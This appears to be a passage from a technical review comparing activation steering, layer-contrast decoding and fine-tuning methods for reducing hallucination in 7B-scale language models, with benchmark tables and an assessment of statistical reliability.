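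FactTune-MC is closer to steering, because its labels contain no outside facts. Any gain in accuracy has to come from information the models already had. LLaMA-7B supplied all the confidence scores, so the labels for Llama 2 came from an older model.

### Biographies and medical answers

Tian and colleagues applied ITI and DoLa to SFT models trained to imitate sampled answers to the training prompts. They computed ITI's directions from correct and incorrect claims in the training answers, so ITI did not have to transfer from TruthfulQA's misconceptions to a different kind of text. The first table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama 2-7B, and the percentage of claims that were correct. The chat model is Meta's own version, trained with RLHF.

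| Llama 2-7B | Biographies: right | Wrong | Correct | Medical: right | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT with DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 69.6% | 9.7 | 4.4 | 69.0% |
| SFT with ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 | 4.1 | 73.0% |
| RLHF chat model | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune-MC | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |
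| FactTune-FS | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |

The results for the original LLaMA-7B, which has no official chat version, were as follows:

| LLaMA-7B | Biographies: right | Wrong | Correct | Medical: right | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% | 10.8 | 6.3 | 63.0% |
| SFT with DoLa | 11.8 | 3.8 | 75.4% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 57.6% |
| SFT with ITI | 11.7 | 6.7 | 66.9% | 8.9 | 5.2 | 63.3% |
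| FactTune-MC | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 64.2% |
| FactTune-FS | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% | 10.9 | 4.5 | 70.7% |

FactTune-FS raised the share of correct claims by 8 to 24 percentage points over SFT. It was the only method that produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than SFT in every test. The other methods usually improved one count but worsened the other. FactTune-MC cut the errors in Llama 2's biographies by 60% but also slightly reduced the number of correct claims.

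ITI gained 6 to 10 points in three tests and nothing on LLaMA-7B's medical answers. On Llama 2's medical answers, it beat FactTune-MC, 73.0% to 70.4%. ITI did better on these long answers than its poor transfer from TruthfulQA would suggest, most likely because its directions came from the task itself. But anyone with thousands of checked claims to compute directions from could also use the same claims for DPO, which gained more.

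DoLa's results were inconsistent. It raised LLaMA-7B's score by 19 points on biographies but lowered it by 5 on medical answers. On Llama 2, it had no effect on biographies and raised the score on medical answers by 5 points.

With FactTune-FS, 10.5% of claims in biographies and 21.7% in medical answers were false, compared with 25.2% and 36.4% for the chat model. This compares training for two narrow tasks with training for general helpfulness, so it provides little evidence about RLHF with a reward for accuracy. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-FS to the chat model itself, the share of false claims fell less, to 16.9% in biographies and 31.8% in medical answers.

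### How far to trust the comparison

The test sets cover only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and the scores may rest on fewer answers than that implies. Nearly all the average counts are multiples of 1/32 (12.19, for example, is 390/32), which suggests 32 answers per score. Suppose that the share of correct claims varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of one average is then

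$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{32}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points},$$

and that of a difference between two methods is about 5 points, or somewhat less because both respond to the same prompts. FactTune-FS's gain of 19 points on Llama 2's biographies is far too large to be chance. ITI's 6 points on the same task could be.

Tian and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they trained FactTune-FS on the same metric they used to evaluate it. A model trained this way can learn to write claims that pass the check, such as vague ones. The FactTune-MC results partly address this concern, because its training labels did not use Wikipedia and it still beat SFT in all four tests, though by only one point on LLaMA-7B's medical answers.

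Human raters also checked answers, but only for LLaMA-7B and only for SFT and FactTune-FS. They counted the facts and errors in each answer using the relevant Wikipedia article. By their count, FactTune-FS raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical answers, so the gains don't come only from quirks of the automatic checker. The size of the gains is less certain, because the automatic scores reported beside the human ones don't match the main results. For medical answers, those automatic scores rise by 27 points, from 53.4% to 80.6%, while the main results show a rise of 8 points. The raters probably saw a different sample of answers.

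The training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS less conversational than SFT on 77.5% of LLaMA-7B's answers and 65.6% of Llama 2's. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

All the people and conditions had Wikipedia pages, and the people were well known, so the comparison doesn't cover the obscure subjects on which models hallucinate most. It also doesn't include any model larger than 7 billion parameters.

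### When labels are scarce

Fine-tuning looks much weaker with little data. In their test with about 40 TruthfulQA questions, Li and colleagues also tried SFT and few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples into the prompt. All scores are for LLaMA-7B and are percentages, except cross-entropy on web text, where lower is better.

| Method | True\*informative | True | MC1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
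| Unmodified | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 |
| SFT | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 2.10 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 2.48 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | not stated |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | not stated |

Prompting beat ITI by 6 points with the same examples. Its answers also stayed informative, since the combined score equals the share of true answers. Adding ITI to the prompt gained another 1.9 points, which is less than the variation of about five points that Li and colleagues saw between random seeds. The main reason to choose ITI over prompting is therefore that it adds almost no computation, while a long list of examples takes up room in every prompt.

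SFT raised the share of true answers by 15 points but the combined score by only 6, so many of the new true answers were uninformative. SFT did the least harm to ordinary prediction, because Li and colleagues alternated it with training on web text to stop the model from drifting.

Forty questions are very little training data for a method that adjusts all of a model's weights, and imitation may also be the wrong kind of training for this task. Yin and colleagues cited SFT's poor result here as their reason for using DPO. They trained on 326 TruthfulQA questions, and their models did far better than ITI. Whether ITI or fine-tuning does better thus seems to depend on the amount of data and the type of training, although the two experiments used different models.

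In a later comparison, steering outperformed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) even with more data. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) builds a steering vector from multiple-choice training questions that the model gets wrong. In one variant, the vector is the average activation for these questions followed by the right answers, minus the average for the same questions followed by the model's answers. The method adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer. On TruthfulQA, steering improved Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 22% and SFT by 9%. Steering the SFT model improved it by 27%, but the difference from steering alone was not statistically significant.

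This is weak evidence against fine-tuning. Cui and Chen tuned the strength and layer of the steering vectors on a validation set, but they downloaded their SFT model from Hugging Face, so a different group had chosen its training settings. The model also received all the answer options, and their form alone can reveal the right one.

Their other results are more informative about hallucination. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning (OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge and a law school admission test), steering helped one of three models and gave negligible or inconsistent gains on the other two. It worked on tests of bias, moral judgement and sycophancy. These results are consistent with the idea that steering changes which answer a model favours but does little when the model lacks the knowledge or can't work out the answer.

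### Combining the methods

Steering, layer contrast and fine-tuning act on different parts of the computation, so nothing prevents their use together. Tian and colleagues ran DoLa on their FactTune-FS models and on the Llama 2 chat model:

| Model | Task | Correct, without DoLa | Correct, with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS, LLaMA-7B | Biographies | 81.2% | 86.4% |
| FactTune-FS, LLaMA-7B | Medical | 70.7% | 76.7% |
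| FactTune-FS, Llama 2-7B | Biographies | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| FactTune-FS, Llama 2-7B | Medical | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | Biographies | 74.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | Medical | 63.6% | 58.2% |

DoLa helped in three of the four tests on FactTune models, and Tian and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work through complementary mechanisms. But both sizeable gains were on the original LLaMA, where DoLa has always done best. On Llama 2's medical answers, the counts barely changed, from 12.53 to 12.56 for right statements and from 3.47 to 3.44 for wrong ones. None of the changes in the table is much larger than the likely sampling error.

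The chat model's gain on biographies also conflicts with the *DHI* experiments, where DoLa slightly lowered the same model's FActScore. Those experiments used FActScore's own list of people, which includes obscure ones, so the choice of subjects may explain the difference.

Whether gains add up should depend on whether the methods fix the same errors. If DPO has already made a model give the right answer wherever its activations contain it, steering can't recover any more right answers. Cui and Chen detected no further gain from SFT once the model was steered, as one would expect if the two methods fixed the same errors. But they found that steering added to the benefit of ten worked examples in the prompt, by 16% to 18% on average over TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gain from the same kind of combination, 1.9 points, measured on written answers.

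### Trained vectors: LoFiT

Steering and fine-tuning overlap. ITI's shift can be stored as a bias, a kind of parameter that training normally adjusts, so training can also find the vectors. Yin and colleagues' LoFiT does this in two steps.

The first step selects the heads. LoFiT multiplies the output $z$ of every head by trainable factors,

$$z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. It trains the factors $A$ on the task, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero, and keeps the heads whose factors remain largest. This ranks heads by how much changing them helps the task, whereas ITI ranks them by how well a probe can read them. The second step discards the factors and trains one vector $v$ for each selected head,

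$$z \leftarrow z + v,$$

with all the original weights fixed. For TruthfulQA, the training objective is DPO on pairs of true and false answers.

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with LoRA on written TruthfulQA answers, which GPT-4 graded. The table also repeats ITI's scores. All scores are percentages, and the last column for each model is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

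| Method | Numbers in the final 7B edit | True, Llama 2-7B | True × informative, 7B | True, Llama 2-13B | True × informative, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 35.7 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 36.3 |
| ITI | a few thousand | 52.3 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 36.8 |
| LoFiT | 12,000 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
| LoRA | 4.2 million | 64.3 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 60.8 |

LoFiT matched LoRA with about 1/340 as many trained parameters in the final model, or about 1/30 counting the factors from the first step. Both gained roughly 25 points on each model, while ITI gained 9 on one and almost nothing on the other. Refusals can't explain these gains. Even if every uninformative answer was true, at least 54.7% of LoFiT's answers on the 7B model were both true and informative, compared with at most 35.7% before training.

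After training on TruthfulQA, LoFiT raised Llama 2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 33.7% to 54.5% and left its scores on other tests the same or slightly higher: 76.5% to 76.7% on TriviaQA, 62.9% to 64.4% on Natural Questions and 40.3% to 40.5% on MMLU. LoRA raised MC1 to 51.3% but lost 3 points on TriviaQA. ITI lowered all three of the other scores, but LoFiT's results show that better constant vectors can be added to attention heads without this damage.

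The same figures show how narrow the training was. LoFiT gained 21 points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions but at most 1.5 points on ordinary factual questions. It probably taught the model to reject popular misconceptions, or to recognize the style of the benchmark's true answers, and neither helps a model much in recalling a name or a date. Tian and colleagues trained and tested on biographies, so their result doesn't show broad transfer either.

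### Better heads for the same vectors: REAL

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, kept ITI's vectors but changed how to choose the heads. They suspected that a linear probe misses heads that mix information about truth with other features. For each head, REAL trains a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the head's output into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list and then reconstructs the output. The training also pulls the codes for true answers together and away from those for false ones. Two more small networks learn which code sequences are typical of true and of false answers. REAL uses the ratio of their probabilities to separate true from false answers on held-out examples, and the resulting AUC is the head's score. It then steers the 48 highest-scoring heads, more strongly where the score is higher.

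The table gives MC1 in percent, with ITI's mean-difference vectors in both steered columns.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI's heads | REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

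Plain ITI made the three newest models worse. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. Steering the heads that REAL selects helped every model. The headline improvement of 81.5% is misleading because it compares REAL with ITI on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which ITI had made much worse. Compared with no steering, REAL's gain on that model is 4 points.

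Some of REAL's advantage may come from the steering strength, because its heads seem to tolerate strong steering better than ITI's. When Zhan and colleagues varied the strength on Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI peaked at 35.2%, and REAL scored 36.1% at the same setting. The gap was large only under stronger steering, where REAL reached 42.8% and ITI fell to 26.1%.

The choice of heads matters much less once the vectors are trained. With LoFiT's trained vectors, the heads REAL selected raised MC1 by only 1.3 to 1.5 points on three Llama models. Training evidently makes up for a poorer choice of heads, as Yin and colleagues' tests with random heads had already suggested.

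Zhan and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge written answers, but those results are hard to believe. The judge rated only 5% of the unsteered Llama 2-7B-Chat's answers informative, while the share was over 90% in other studies of the same model and benchmark. The judging prompt or the way the model generated its answers must have been very different, so the reported rise in the combined score from 1.8% to 21.4% is not comparable with any other result for this model.

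REAL is less simple than ITI. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, so training 1,024 heads one after another takes about 14 hours, though a group with enough memory can train many at once.

### Steering against prompting for other goals

AxBench is a wider test of whether steering can replace prompting or fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models bring each one into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

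$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the question gets nothing.

Each steering method in the table learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, except the sparse autoencoder, which supplied ready-made directions with existing labels. Fine-tuning used only the 72 examples with the concept. The prompts were instructions that a language model wrote for each concept. The table gives scores averaged over two layers per model, and each method's AUC for detecting the concept in existing text.

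| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Full SFT (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

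LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns small edits to a model's activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

The difference in means and the probe weights detected concepts as well as any method but steered poorly. The difference in means still steered more than twice as well as the probe weights, and Li and colleagues found the same ranking for truth. Training the direction for steering, as ReFT-r1 does, closed much of the gap to fine-tuning, similar to LoFiT's result on TruthfulQA. Prompting improved greatly from the smaller model to the larger one, while the difference in means did not improve, so the gap between these two methods may well be wider on today's much larger models.

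Sparse autoencoders did badly on this benchmark, but a later result suggests this was partly because of how researchers chose the features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Wu and colleagues used features that an automatic pipeline had labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with supervision and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, though that would still be well below the score for prompting.

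AxBench's ranking may not hold for factual accuracy, which the benchmark doesn't measure. An instruction to avoid falsehoods is less specific than one to mention a bridge, because it doesn't identify which of the model's likely answers are false. GPT-3 mostly declined to answer when given such an instruction. Prompts that include examples or ask for reasoning have worked better on factual questions, as Li and colleagues' few-shot result and Sun's trivia results show.

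### Practical differences

Steering is quick to set up. Cui and Chen needed about 100 seconds to build, tune and test a vector on a benchmark of 4,000 questions, and they estimate that reinforcement learning takes hours or days. Their vectors take up less than 10 kilobytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, against about 50 megabytes for a set of LoRA-style matrices. A developer can store many vectors and switch each one on only for the tasks it suits. This matters because the side effects can be large. Vectors for TruthfulQA lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 13 points when the tuning allowed high strengths, and by about 9 when it did not.

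Reversibility is a smaller advantage over fine-tuning than it seems, because a developer can remove LoRA's matrices as easily as a steering vector. After full fine-tuning, anyone who kept a copy of the old model can go back to it.

The choice of method may depend on access to the model before it depends on accuracy. People who use a closed model through an interface usually can't see its activations or middle layers, so they can't use ITI or DoLa, but some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

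The table compares ITI, DoLa, LoFiT's trained vectors, and fine-tuning with a reward for factual accuracy. Its last row covers facts the model has not learned. In that row, the entries for the first three methods are inferred from how the methods work, not from a direct test.

| | ITI | DoLa | LoFiT | Fine-tuning for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | About 40 questions with true and false answers | None for training; some known answers to choose layers | A few hundred questions with true and false answers | Thousands of answers or pairs, which software can label |
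| Training cost | Small probes on recorded activations | None; two to four trial runs | Training of about 130,000 numbers, then 12,000 | Highest; checking claims can need many GPUs |
| Cost per token | Almost none | 1–8% more time | Almost none | None |
| Access needed | Activations, or weights to store the bias | Middle layers and output head | Weights | Weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning |
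| Reversibility | Remove the vectors | Switch it off | Remove the vectors | Remove the LoRA matrices, or restore the old weights |
| Side effects | More refusals; losses on other tests | Repetition; large losses on some newer models | Little loss in the one model tested | Depends on the reward: padding, changed style, more confident errors |
| New facts | No | No | Hardly any, with so few trained numbers | Possible, but training on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination |
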